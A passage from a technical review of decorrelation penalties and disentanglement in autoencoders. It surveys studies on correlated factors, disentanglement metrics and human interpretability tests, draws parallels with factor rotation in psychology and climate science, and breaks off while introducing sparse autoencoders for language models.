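Träuble and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a VAE can match the distribution of data with correlated factors exactly only if its code is entangled. This is because a VAE's prior treats the latent dimensions as independent. A disentangled model, with one dimension for height and another for foot size, would therefore generate short people with large feet as often as if the two were unrelated, which is more often than they appear in real data.

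Most standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation, because they average over many factors and only one pair was correlated. The entangled models spread the information over the wrong axes, but they still captured it and were useful. One could reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in its training data, and it placed them sensibly in the latent space.

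A few labels were enough to correct much of this. Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled dimensions, fitted a linear regression that predicted the two factors from them, and replaced the dimensions with the predictions. The score for the most strongly correlated Shapes3D pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. The linear repair fails for factors without a natural order, such as colour, and when more than two dimensions share the information. The new dimensions are also correlated with each other, because accurate predictions of correlated factors are correlated.

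Training on pairs of images worked even better. Träuble and colleagues used pairs that differed in one factor, without labelling which one, and the models often achieved perfect disentanglement scores at every strength of correlation. Consecutive video frames may provide such pairs, but a table of patients who were each measured once does not.

### Alignment against independence

If the factors have labels, one can choose how much correlation between latent dimensions to accept. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, study this choice for linear transformations of a code. They give each covariate, an observed property such as a tumour's subtype, its own latent dimension, and measure alignment by summing the correlations between the dimensions and their covariates.

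They derive four solutions. The first maximises alignment with no limit on the correlations between dimensions, and the second requires those correlations to be zero. The third uses a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to move gradually from the uncorrelated solution to the unrestricted one. The fourth, the exclusive solution, makes each dimension uncorrelated with every covariate except its own. The table applies their formulas to height and weight, assuming that the code contains both exactly. The last column gives the SAP score, which is the difference between how well a factor's best and second-best dimensions predict it.

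| Solution | With own factor | With other factor | Between dimensions | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Halfway ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Unrestricted ($\lambda = 1$) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Exclusive | 0.80 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.64 |

Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that alignment is always lowest for the exclusive solution and never falls as $\lambda$ rises. To remove every trace of weight from the height dimension, the code has to subtract the part of height that weight predicts. Doing the same for the weight dimension makes the two dimensions negatively correlated, as in the exclusive row.

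A high SAP score for a decorrelated code is weak evidence when the factors may be correlated. In the SAP column, a code that contains height and weight exactly scores 0.64, while the uncorrelated mixtures score 0.80. Łazęcka and Szczurek likewise found in simulations that SAP favoured small values of $\lambda$, whereas two other measures favoured large ones. Those measures assess whether each dimension carries information about one covariate and whether each covariate depends on one dimension.

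They also tested the method on molecular data from 150 breast cancer patients, with three tumour subtypes as covariates. The subtypes are necessarily correlated because each patient can have only one. Individual dimensions explained the most variance at full alignment and the least when the dimensions had to be uncorrelated.

The solutions from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$ take only a few lines to compute for a trained code:

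```python
def align(z, y, lam):                        # codes and covariates, one row per input
    z = z - z.mean(dim=0)
    y = (y - y.mean(dim=0)) / y.std(dim=0)
    n = len(z) - 1
    values, vectors = torch.linalg.eigh(z.T @ z / n)
    W = vectors @ torch.diag(values ** -0.5) @ vectors.T
    U, _, Vt = torch.linalg.svd(W @ (z.T @ y / n), full_matrices=False)
    white = z @ W @ U @ Vt                   # the uncorrelated solution
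    A = white.T @ y / n
    T = lam * A + (1 - lam) * torch.eye(len(A))
    return white @ (T / T.norm(dim=0))
```

At $\lambda = 1$, each output is the linear regression prediction of its covariate, scaled to unit variance. This is essentially the correction that Träuble and colleagues made with 100 labels. Inactive dimensions should be removed before whitening, which would magnify their noise.

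### A lower weight or a tolerated correlation

The simplest remedy during training is to lower the penalty weight. This relies on something else in the loss favouring the real factors. In an ordinary autoencoder, the rest of the loss may not favour them, because the decoder can undo the mixing. Even a small weight can then eventually lead the model to mix the factors so that its latent dimensions are uncorrelated.

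Some evidence for a weaker penalty comes from VAEs. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, found that raising β in a β-VAE, which pushes the latent dimensions towards independence, made disentanglement worse when the factors in the training data were correlated.

Another option is to penalise only correlations above a tolerated level $\tau$:

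$$\sum_{k \neq l} \max\left(0,\; |r_{kl}| - \tau\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.3$, each dimension in the example can have a correlation of 0.99 with its own factor. The tolerance also stops the penalty from responding to small chance correlations in a minibatch. But it only allows a better code, and it allows many worse ones too. Choosing $\tau$ also requires guessing how correlated the unknown factors are.

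### Penalising only between blocks

A block penalty like XCov does not penalise correlations within the named block. If height and weight both have labels, their dimensions can be as correlated as height and weight are in the data, and the penalty only keeps the rest of the code from repeating their information.

The single-cell model scCBGM works this way. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tested it on immune cells, some of which had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. The model had to predict how untreated cells of a given subtype would look after treatment, without having seen treated cells of that subtype. The error was the distance between the predicted and real treated cells, divided by the distance from the real treated cells to the most similar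 group in the training data. An error below 1 means the prediction was closer to the real treated cells than that group was.

Averaged over 14 subtypes, the error was 0.598 with the covariance penalty and 3.676 without it. With a simpler decoder, the errors were 0.557 and 4.038. This is strong evidence that the penalty helps with editing, since the compared models otherwise had the same design.

In a second test, Andersson and colleagues trained a classifier to detect treatment from the unnamed part of the code. It scored 0.558 when treatment was a named concept and 0.9988 when it was not, where guessing gives 0.5. Naming the concept clearly moved information about treatment out of the unnamed part, but both models had the penalty, so the comparison does not show what the penalty contributed.

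The method assumes that the unnamed factors are independent of the named ones. This is plausible for a treatment given in a laboratory, but less so for cell type, which was also a named concept, because a cell's subtype depends on its type. Where the assumption fails, a block penalty creates the same conflict between blocks that an ordinary penalty creates between single dimensions.

### Decorrelating within groups

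Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, require independence only among inputs that share the value of a factor. Among people of the same height, an exact height dimension is constant, so it cannot vary with the weight dimension. In the symmetric code, one dimension falls with weight within such a group and the other rises, so their correlation is −1. The within-group penalty is therefore zero for the right code and large for the symmetric one, the reverse of the ordinary penalty. The within-group penalty should use covariances, because a correlation is undefined when one dimension is constant.

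Funke and colleagues worked through a case with two factors correlated at 0.8 and slightly noisy measurements. They calculated how much of the factors' variance each method could explain, first in the training population and then in one where the factors were uncorrelated.

| Requirement | Factors correlated at 0.8 | Factors uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
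| Also independent dimensions | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Also independent within groups | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without an independence requirement, the model uses each factor to help predict the other, which stops working when the correlation disappears. Requiring full independence gives worse results in both populations. Even with perfect measurements, a model with this requirement could explain only 80% of the variance at this correlation. Requiring independence within groups is one percentage point worse in training but loses nothing when the population changes.

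This method requires labels for the correlated factors. Grouping by a common cause, such as age or sex, requires less labelling, but it works only if that cause accounts for the whole correlation. Height and weight, for example, are still correlated among women of the same age.

### Requiring only that all combinations be possible

Roth and colleagues' method needs no labels. They assume that any value of one factor can occur with any value of another, however rarely. For example, cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand.

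For each pair of dimensions, their penalty forms every combination of the values found in a minibatch and measures the distance from each combination to the nearest code in that minibatch. The largest of these distances is the penalty for that pair. If a minibatch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the combination (0, 1) is at a distance of 1 from both, so the penalty is 1. Adding one example each of (0, 1) and (1, 0) reduces it to zero. The penalty would still be zero if (0, 0) and (1, 1) each made up 45% of the data and the other two codes 5% each, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

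Roth and colleagues trained models on data whose factors were correlated and tested them on data whose factors were not. They used the DCI disentanglement score, which is 100 when each dimension helps to predict only one factor. The table gives median scores on Shapes3D.

| Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of factors | 71.6 | 80.9 |
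| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor correlated with all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty helped in every row, including the one without correlation, but correlation still lowered the scores. Scores on the other datasets were much lower. On dSprites with one correlated pair, for example, the penalty raised the score from 9.5 to 19.7.

This penalty also works poorly with small minibatches. If (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5% of the data, about a third of minibatches of 32 will lack at least one of them, and the penalty will treat a possible combination as missing. The assumption also suits factors with firm limits, such as position in a picture, better than factors with bell-shaped distributions. Hardly any minibatch contains a very tall person with a very low weight, so for height and weight this penalty may also favour a less correlated code. Like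 a covariance penalty, it gets smaller when the whole code is scaled down, so the loss needs another term to keep the code from shrinking.

### The case for an uncorrelated code

Uncorrelated dimensions still have practical advantages when the factors are correlated, such as not counting the same information twice. The lung study gives most weight to similar patients, so distances between codes matter. Suppose two patients differ by one standard deviation in both height and weight. If the code contains the factors exactly, their squared distance is 2 whether the taller patient is the heavier or the lighter one. In either of the uncorrelated codes, it is 1.25 if the taller patient is heavier and 5 if the taller patient is lighter. The distance is therefore smaller for the common pattern than for the unusual one, which is often what a measure of similarity should do.

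Separate effects are also easier to estimate, though the gain is smaller than at a correlation of 0.9. A correlation of 0.6 between predictors makes the standard errors of their coefficients 25% larger.

But the more precise coefficients measure something different. If quality of life depends on weight alone, a regression on the exact factors gives coefficients of 0 for height and 1 for weight. The symmetric code gives 0.32 and 0.95, so a reader who calls the first dimension "height" would wrongly conclude that height matters. The sequential code gives 0.6 and 0.8, which can be read correctly as the total association with height and the additional association with being heavy for one's height. The argument for decorrelation is therefore strongest when the factors have a natural order and the names of the dimensions reflect it.

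### Deciding when the factors are unknown

Neither the penalty nor the reconstruction error can reveal the conflict, so the choice has to depend on what the code is for and what is known about the data. If the code is used only for prediction or for measuring similarity, mixed dimensions do little harm and the penalty is a reasonable default. If people will name the dimensions or change them one at a time, it is safer to assume that the factors are correlated, unless the data come from an experiment or simulation that varied them independently. Psychologists often make the same assumption about the factors behind test scores.

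The most useful next step is to label about 100 inputs for two or three factors that probably matter, then regress each latent dimension on all the labelled factors together. In the example, the first dimension of the symmetric code has a coefficient of −0.40 on weight, while an exact height dimension has a coefficient of zero. Plain correlations would wrongly suggest that the exact dimension is the more mixed one, because its correlation with weight is 0.6 and the mixed dimension's is only 0.32. If the regressions show mixing, the same labels can help realign the code without retraining.

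Without labels, data from another population can at least show how well a dimension's name applies there. The dimensions are uncorrelated in the training population, but not necessarily in others. If height and weight were uncorrelated in a second group of patients, the two dimensions of the symmetric code would have a correlation of −0.6 there. A large change in correlation means that names chosen in the first group need checking before anyone uses them in the second.

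## Tests against known factors and with people

Testing whether a decorrelation penalty makes a code easier to interpret requires training the same model with and without the penalty. Each version needs several random seeds, because a single lucky run can look like an effect of the penalty. The test also needs a measure of interpretability, such as how well the dimensions match known factors or how well people can use them. Low correlation between dimensions is not such a measure, because the penalty produces it by design.

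Most of the studies described so far give limited evidence on whether the penalty makes the dimensions easier to interpret. Behrens and colleagues did not train their lung model without the penalty. Kumar and colleagues compared DIP-VAE with an ordinary VAE on labelled data, but report only one figure per setting. Schwarz and colleagues trained each model five times, but their fluid flows have no labelled factors to compare the dimensions with. The 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues has an unpenalised baseline, 50 seeds per setting and six measures of disentanglement. Yeats and colleagues also compare models with and without a penalty, but mainly a penalty on statistical dependence in general rather than on correlation alone.

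### What the disentanglement scores measure

All six measures in the 2019 study require known factors. One is the SAP score, and two others, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, rely on holding a factor fixed. To compute the FactorVAE score, one draws a batch of 64 images that share the value of one factor, such as size, and finds the latent dimension that varies least compared with its usual variance. If size has its own dimension, that dimension should vary least. The score is how often a simple voting rule correctly identifies the fixed factor from the least-varying dimension. The BetaVAE score uses a linear classifier on the differences between two such batches.

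The mutual information gap (MIG) resembles the SAP score, but uses mutual information and so also detects nonlinear relationships:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I_{(1)k} - I_{(2)k}}{H(s_k)}$$

Here $I_{(1)k}$ and $I_{(2)k}$ are the two highest values of mutual information between factor $s_k$ and any single dimension, and $H(s_k)$ is the factor's entropy.

The last two measures start from the dimensions instead of the factors. For DCI Disentanglement, one trains decision trees to predict each factor from the code and records how much they rely on each dimension. If $p_{ik}$ is the share of dimension $i$'s importance that goes to factor $k$, the dimension scores

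$$D_i = 1 + \sum_k p_{ik}\log_K p_{ik}$$

A dimension scores 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to dimensions with more total importance. Modularity is a similar measure based on mutual information.

The difference matters for a correlation penalty. The table shows ideal scores for two independent yes-or-no factors, except in the last row, where the factors are normally distributed. The Modularity scores exclude unused dimensions.

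| Code | MIG | DCI Disentanglement | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension for each factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus a copy of the first dimension | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One dimension with four values, one per combination of factors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two dimensions, each an equal mixture of both factors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the copy in the second row raises the MIG from 0.5 to 1, although the remaining dimensions mean exactly what they did before. A penalty could therefore improve the MIG or the SAP score just by preventing copies. DCI Disentanglement and Modularity do not have this problem, so they are better suited to testing whether the penalty changes what each dimension means. DCI Disentanglement is short enough to write out:

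```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.ensemble import GradientBoostingClassifier

def dci_disentanglement(z, factors):         # one row per input; two or more factors
    R = np.stack([GradientBoostingClassifier().fit(z, f).feature_importances_
                  for f in factors.T], axis=1)
    p = R / (R.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True) + 1e-12)
    D = 1 + (p * np.log(p + 1e-12)).sum(axis=1) / np.log(R.shape[1])
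    return (D * R.sum(axis=1)).sum() / R.sum()
```

The function treats factors as categories, as the 2019 study did, so continuous factors have to be sorted into bins first.

### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues compared six kinds of VAE: β-VAE; the two versions of DIP-VAE; FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise total correlation; and AnnealedVAE, which gradually relaxes a limit on the KL divergence. They trained each kind with six weights and 50 seeds on seven image datasets, giving 12,600 models, all with ten latent dimensions and the same network design. A β-VAE or β-TCVAE with β = 1 is an ordinary VAE, so the study includes models with no added penalty.

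No method was consistently better than the others, and their scores overlapped heavily. A run with a good random seed and a poor penalty weight often beat a run with a poor seed and a good weight. Predicting the scores from the method alone explained 37% of their variance on average, and adding the weight raised this to 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed.

These averages hide large differences between datasets. The table averages the study's figures over the six measures.

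| Dataset | Method alone | Method and weight | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (2D Shapes) | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 65% | 83% | 17% |

The seed's apparent effect also depends partly on the measure used to score the codes. Averaged over datasets, the seed accounts for 51% of the variance in the SAP score and 27% of the variance in DCI Disentanglement.

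The 37% describes differences among six methods, four of which always had some extra term, so it also does not measure the effect of adding a penalty. A method that fails on one dataset increases the figure. AnnealedVAE, for example, did badly on Scream-dSprites, where the shapes appear on patches of a Munch painting.

DIP-VAE-I was the only method whose mean codes consistently had little linear correlation, yet its disentanglement scores overlapped with those of the other methods. This suggests that low correlation is not enough for disentanglement.

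### Choosing a good model without labels

Because seeds matter so much, it would help to recognise a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues tested the reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the ELBO, and the total correlation estimated from a fitted normal distribution. None of these was consistently related to the disentanglement scores. So someone who trains 50 models and keeps the one with the least correlated code has no good reason to expect it to be the most disentangled.

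Labels from another dataset helped only a little in choosing a method and weight. The researchers picked the combination with the best score on one seed, then compared it with a randomly chosen model on another seed. The chosen combination did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the dataset and measure stayed the same, 59.3% when the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both changed. Guessing would give about 50%.

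The study also tested whether disentangled codes make later learning easier, by training classifiers on 10 to 10,000 labelled examples to predict the factors from the codes. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed. The relationship between total correlation and classification accuracy ranged from mildly negative to mildly positive, depending on the dataset.

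### Limits of the study

Locatello and colleagues note that they used only images, most of them synthetic, with a small number of independent factors. They did not vary the network design, the number of latent dimensions or the minibatch size, and they add that other weights might have favoured particular methods.

Two of these choices affect DIP-VAE in particular. The minibatches contained 64 images, whereas Kumar and colleagues used 400. By the formula given earlier, two unrelated dimensions have an average squared correlation of 0.016 in a minibatch of 64 and 0.0025 in one of 400, so the penalty's estimates were noisier. DIP-VAE-II also lacked the third-order penalty that Kumar and colleagues used on 2D Shapes.

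The factors in these tests are independent, which is the most favourable case for decorrelation because the correct code has no correlations to penalise. The disappointing results are therefore hard to attribute to a conflict between the penalty and the real factors.

In 2020, Locatello and colleagues extended the study to over 14,000 models, adding a dataset of robot-arm images and a seventh measure. They reached similar conclusions but also found that the measures disagreed systematically. Some disagreements came from different definitions of disentanglement, and others from how each measure estimates the link between factors and dimensions.

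### Replies and later results

One reply came from Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They suggest comparing several runs with one another instead of scoring each run alone. Their idea is that disentangled codes from different seeds should resemble each other, while there are many ways to be entangled. For each pair of runs, they calculate the similarity $R(a,b)$ between every dimension $a$ of one and every dimension $b$ of the other. Each dimension then contributes

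$$\frac{\max_a R(a,b)^2}{\sum_a R(a,b)}$$

which is high when it has one close match and little similarity to anything else. If two runs have the same two uncorrelated dimensions, the score is 1. If the axes of one run are at 45 degrees to those of the other, every similarity is 0.71 and the score is 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested this method on 5,400 models from six methods, including both versions of DIP-VAE. On the two datasets with known factors, it ranked settings about as well as the supervised measures did. This doesn't contradict the 2019 study, which tested only scores calculated from one model at a time. The method requires training many seeds, and runs that all learn the same mixture would still score well. Duan and colleagues also question whether the labels provide a single right answer. For example, colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green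 and blue, but a supervised score counts only one of these as correct.

Using a few labels may be simpler. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that existing measures can be used to select good models even with very few, imprecise labels. According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), that study used 100 to 1,000 labelled images (100 is about 0.01% of dSprites) to choose from groups of 36 models, each group combining six weights with six seeds. DIP-VAE-I was one of the four methods tested. But *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that measures based on predictors or mutual information, including DCI Disentanglement and MIG, need about 500 samples for trustworthy estimates. Both findings can be true, because picking a good model from a varied group takes less precision than estimating its score. The 2026 study also warns that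 measures can conflate disentanglement with how predictable the factors are from one another, which is a particular problem when the real factors are correlated.

The strongest evidence in favour of penalising dependence comes from Yeats and colleagues. They trained an autoencoder with noise in its code and a penalty on how well each dimension can be predicted from all the others. On dSprites, adding the penalty raised DCI Disentanglement from about 0.03 to about 0.45 and the MIG from about 0.03 to 0.35. Preventing copies cannot explain the rise in DCI Disentanglement. But the penalty also gave more weight to dimensions with a wide spread of values, and Yeats and colleagues report that this helped to align the dimensions with the factors, so removing dependence accounts for only part of the improvement.

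The logarithm of their dependence estimate also had a correlation of −0.82 with the MIG, a measure of disentanglement, across models trained on dSprites and on signals from a simulated particle accelerator. This looks more promising than the total correlation in the 2019 study, perhaps because the 2019 measure captured only linear dependence. Part of the −0.82 correlation probably comes from including models with no penalty, which had high dependence and low MIG scores.

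The same experiments include a more direct test of a covariance penalty, using DIP-VAE-II. On the accelerator signals, which have just two factors, stronger regularisation raised the scores of every method, including DIP-VAE-II. However, DIP-VAE-II had the lowest average scores there and tended to do worse than the other methods on dSprites.

Scores still depend on the random seed in recent work. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI scores on dSprites that range across seeds from 0.096 to 0.314 for DIP-VAE-II and from 0.157 to 0.471 for the β-VAE, so the ranking of the two methods can depend on which runs are compared. FactorVAE's scores varied much less on Shapes3D, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Some studies still report only one run. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational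 Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds but reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error for each family of models, and acknowledges that this shows the best case instead of the expected one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentanglement in Difference* that disentanglement scores do not consistently improve as total correlation falls. They use this to argue for their own method, which trains a network to make changes along different dimensions look as different as possible.

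Newer methods can outperform those that penalise dependence between latent dimensions, by more than the results vary between seeds. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares its method with seven others, using ten seeds. The table shows averages and standard deviations for three of these methods.

| Dataset and score | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | Compositional method |
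|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, FactorVAE score | 0.906 ± 0.052 | 0.855 ± 0.082 | 0.877 ± 0.089 |
| Cars3D, DCI | 0.161 ± 0.019 | 0.140 ± 0.019 | 0.365 ± 0.073 |
| Shapes3D, DCI | 0.611 ± 0.082 | 0.613 ± 0.114 | 0.837 ± 0.105 |
| MPI3D, DCI | 0.240 ± 0.051 | 0.237 ± 0.056 | 0.458 ± 0.052 |

The 2019 finding that random seeds matter more than methods therefore applies to the methods of that time. The Cars3D results also show why one score is not enough, because FactorVAE scores nearly perfectly there on the FactorVAE score but poorly on DCI.

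Models trained with different seeds can learn a dimension that assigns nearly the same values to the same pictures but changes the decoded image differently. On photographs of celebrities, Galperin and Köthe found that about six FactorVAE dimensions had squared correlations of at least 0.95 across seeds. The directions in which the six best-matched dimensions changed the decoded image agreed less well, at 0.89 to 0.70. Both the values and the image changes are worth checking before naming a dimension.

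### Rebuilding pictures with sliders

Scores based on known factors don't measure whether people can understand the dimensions. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this with a matching task. Participants saw a target picture and a second picture, which they tried to match to the target using one slider for each latent dimension. The second picture changed immediately when they moved a slider. Participants who had not succeeded after 30 or 45 seconds could skip to the next question. The model produced every target, so a solution always existed.

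The researchers first used dSprites and Sinelines, two datasets with known factors. Each curve in Sinelines combines a straight line with a sine wave. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder whose sliders controlled the true factors. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried all three models. Times are averages per question.

| Dataset | Model | DCI | Solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
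| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 81 s |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 97 s |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 49 s |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 99 s |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 53 s |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 70 s |

In both datasets, people solved more problems using the codes with higher DCI scores. This suggests that the score measures something people can use, although three models per dataset are too few to establish a general relationship. Completion times followed this pattern less consistently, partly because giving up early also produces a short time.

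In a smaller study, one participant who was thinking aloud noticed that two dimensions of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally. Horizontal and vertical position were independent, but the model had rotated the axes. The participant could partly work out what the sliders did, but found the diagonal movement confusing and had to experiment more.

The researchers also tried a simpler task, in which people looked at example pictures and guessed whether one dimension was low, medium or high. With Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They were matching pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant, so recognising high and low examples is weak evidence that someone understands a dimension.

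### Whether the human study isolates decorrelation

The closest comparison used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It had 105 online participants, with 15 assigned to each model. The semi-supervised model is a β-TCVAE with an extra control for the digit, learned from labels. InfoGAN is a generator trained so that its latent dimensions can be recovered from the pictures it produces.

| Model | Dimensions | Solved | Difficulty (1–7) | Reconstruction error |
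|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 73% | 3.4 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 71% | 4.4 | 20.7 |

The β-TCVAE differs from the VAE only in its extra penalty on total correlation. People solved 62% of the problems with the β-TCVAE and 40% with the VAE. The reported standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 43 percentage points for the gain. This result is encouraging, but it is far from meeting the strict threshold that Ross and colleagues set because they ran 435 statistical tests.

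The interval also covers only differences between participants. Ross and colleagues do not mention training each model more than once, so the gain could come from a lucky random seed. The β-TCVAE also had a higher reconstruction error, which suggests that it could produce a narrower range of pictures, so its targets may have been easier to reach by trial and error. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the semi-supervised model reconstructed more accurately than the β-TCVAE and people still did better with it. That is a fair answer for the semi-supervised model, but it doesn't settle the comparison between the VAE and the β-TCVAE.

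In addition, the penalty was on total correlation, which includes nonlinear dependence. The study therefore gives some evidence that reducing dependence helps people, but it does not test a penalty on correlation alone.

Excluding people who solved none of the seven problems probably made the differences look smaller. Only 42% of those who tried the ten-dimensional autoencoder remained, compared with 88% for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model.

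In a separate study, ten students thought aloud and could name the sliders. All ten found the semi-supervised model easier to understand than the autoencoder, and eight said the same of the β-TCVAE. Several gave the semi-supervised sliders matching names, such as "thickness" and "rotation". Students named one β-TCVAE slider "diagonal", "rotate" and "4-5-3", which suggests that it changed the digit as well as the style. Training with labels for the factor people cared about most helped in a way that the penalty alone did not.

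Later studies with people address different questions. *GANSlider* (2022) found that controlling an image generator can become difficult with as few as ten sliders. Strips of preview pictures made people's actions more purposeful, but were not always enough to explain the dimensions. In *GANravel* (2023), participants disentangled directions themselves and succeeded in all the tasks. *LatentGandr* (2026) compares sliders based on principal components of the whole latent space with an interface based on principal components of small neighbourhoods. Because both use principal components, the comparison cannot show the effect of decorrelation.

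A direct test would give people the same autoencoder with and without the correlation penalty. If success rates vary as much as in the MNIST study, the test would need about 31 participants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. The participants should be spread over several trained models, and if the models differ much, the study will need more participants and more models.

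### Correlated and uncorrelated factors in psychology

Psychologists have faced the same choice for almost a century. Factor analysis explains the correlations among test scores in terms of a few underlying factors, which the analyst rotates to make them easier to name. An orthogonal rotation, such as Varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate.

The case for oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate, is that most psychological traits are related. Suppose verbal and spatial ability have a correlation of 0.5, and a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability and zero on spatial ability. If both factors are adjusted equally to make them uncorrelated, the loadings become 0.77 and 0.21, so the test appears to involve some spatial ability. An oblique rotation can keep the second loading at zero and represent the correlation separately.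 If the factors are unrelated, it should give a correlation near zero, so allowing one does little harm.

L. L. Thurstone's work on intelligence is a well-known example of uncorrelated factors hiding a relationship between abilities. In 1938, Thurstone analysed 56 tests taken by 240 students and used uncorrelated factors to describe several separate abilities, such as verbal comprehension, number and space. In later work with schoolchildren, Thurstone allowed the factors to correlate and found that they did. A general factor could account for these correlations, which were central to the debate about intelligence.

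Orthogonal factors are simpler to report and use. Each loading is also the correlation between a test and a factor, whereas oblique factors require one table for loadings and another for correlations. Uncorrelated scores don't overlap linearly when used together in a regression, and the analyst doesn't have to decide how strongly the factors may correlate.

Personality research shows that orthogonal factors can also be meaningful and reproducible. In 1997, McCrae and Costa compared six translations of a personality questionnaire, completed by 7,134 people, with the American original. After Varimax rotation, the same five broad factors appeared in all six, although many narrower traits also loaded on a second factor. Uncorrelated factors can therefore be useful coordinates even if the traits people describe in everyday language overlap.

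A correlation penalty is less flexible than either approach. It keeps the correlations near zero, like an orthogonal rotation, but has no second step to find simple loadings.

### Rotated patterns in climate science

Climate scientists often start with principal components of maps of variables such as sea surface temperature. These components are uncorrelated over time, and their spatial patterns are perpendicular. Both requirements can produce patterns that do not correspond to anything in the climate.

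If temperatures in two ocean regions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.1, the first principal component is their sum, with 55% of the variance, and the second is their difference, with 45%. The second looks like a pattern in which one region warms as the other cools, although the regions tend slightly to warm together. Scaling the two components to equal variance and rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new components that are still uncorrelated. Each has a correlation of 0.999 with one region and 0.05 with the other.

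Principal components of tropical Atlantic temperatures showed the areas north and south of the equator varying in opposite directions, and researchers discussed this "dipole" as a physical pattern. In 1992, Houghton and Tourre rotated the components and obtained separate northern and southern patterns that were not significantly correlated. The original components were already uncorrelated, so it was the rotation that made the patterns easier to read, as with the El Niño indices.

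The US Climate Prediction Center routinely monitors the climate using indices such as the North Atlantic Oscillation, which it calculates from Varimax-rotated components of atmospheric pressure patterns, following work by Barnston and Livezey in 1987.

But rotation has its own assumptions. Varimax favours patterns concentrated in a few places, so it can break up a pattern that spans an ocean. The result also depends on how many components the analyst keeps, and the rotated components no longer appear in order of the variance they explain. In 2002, Dommenget and Latif tested ordinary and rotated components on artificial data with known patterns and found that neither reliably recovered them. They advised against treating either kind as a physical process without other evidence. For a latent dimension, such evidence could come from an experiment or simulation in which the supposed factor is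 changed to see whether the dimension changes too.

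## Tests on the features of language models

Much of the recent work on naming latent dimensions concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a list of numbers called activations and updates it layer by layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers per token. Many of them are hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations.

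### How sparse autoencoders work and how researchers score them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its code has more dimensions than the activations, often tens of thousands, but only a few of them are active for any token. In its basic form,

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

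where $x$ contains the activations for one token and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The last term adds up the values in the code, which pushes most of them to zero. Each latent dimension, usually called a feature, has its own column in $W_D$. This column is the direction the feature writes to, meaning the change it makes to the rebuilt activations. Some newer versions, such as TopK and BatchTopK, keep only the largest values in the code instead of penalising their sum.

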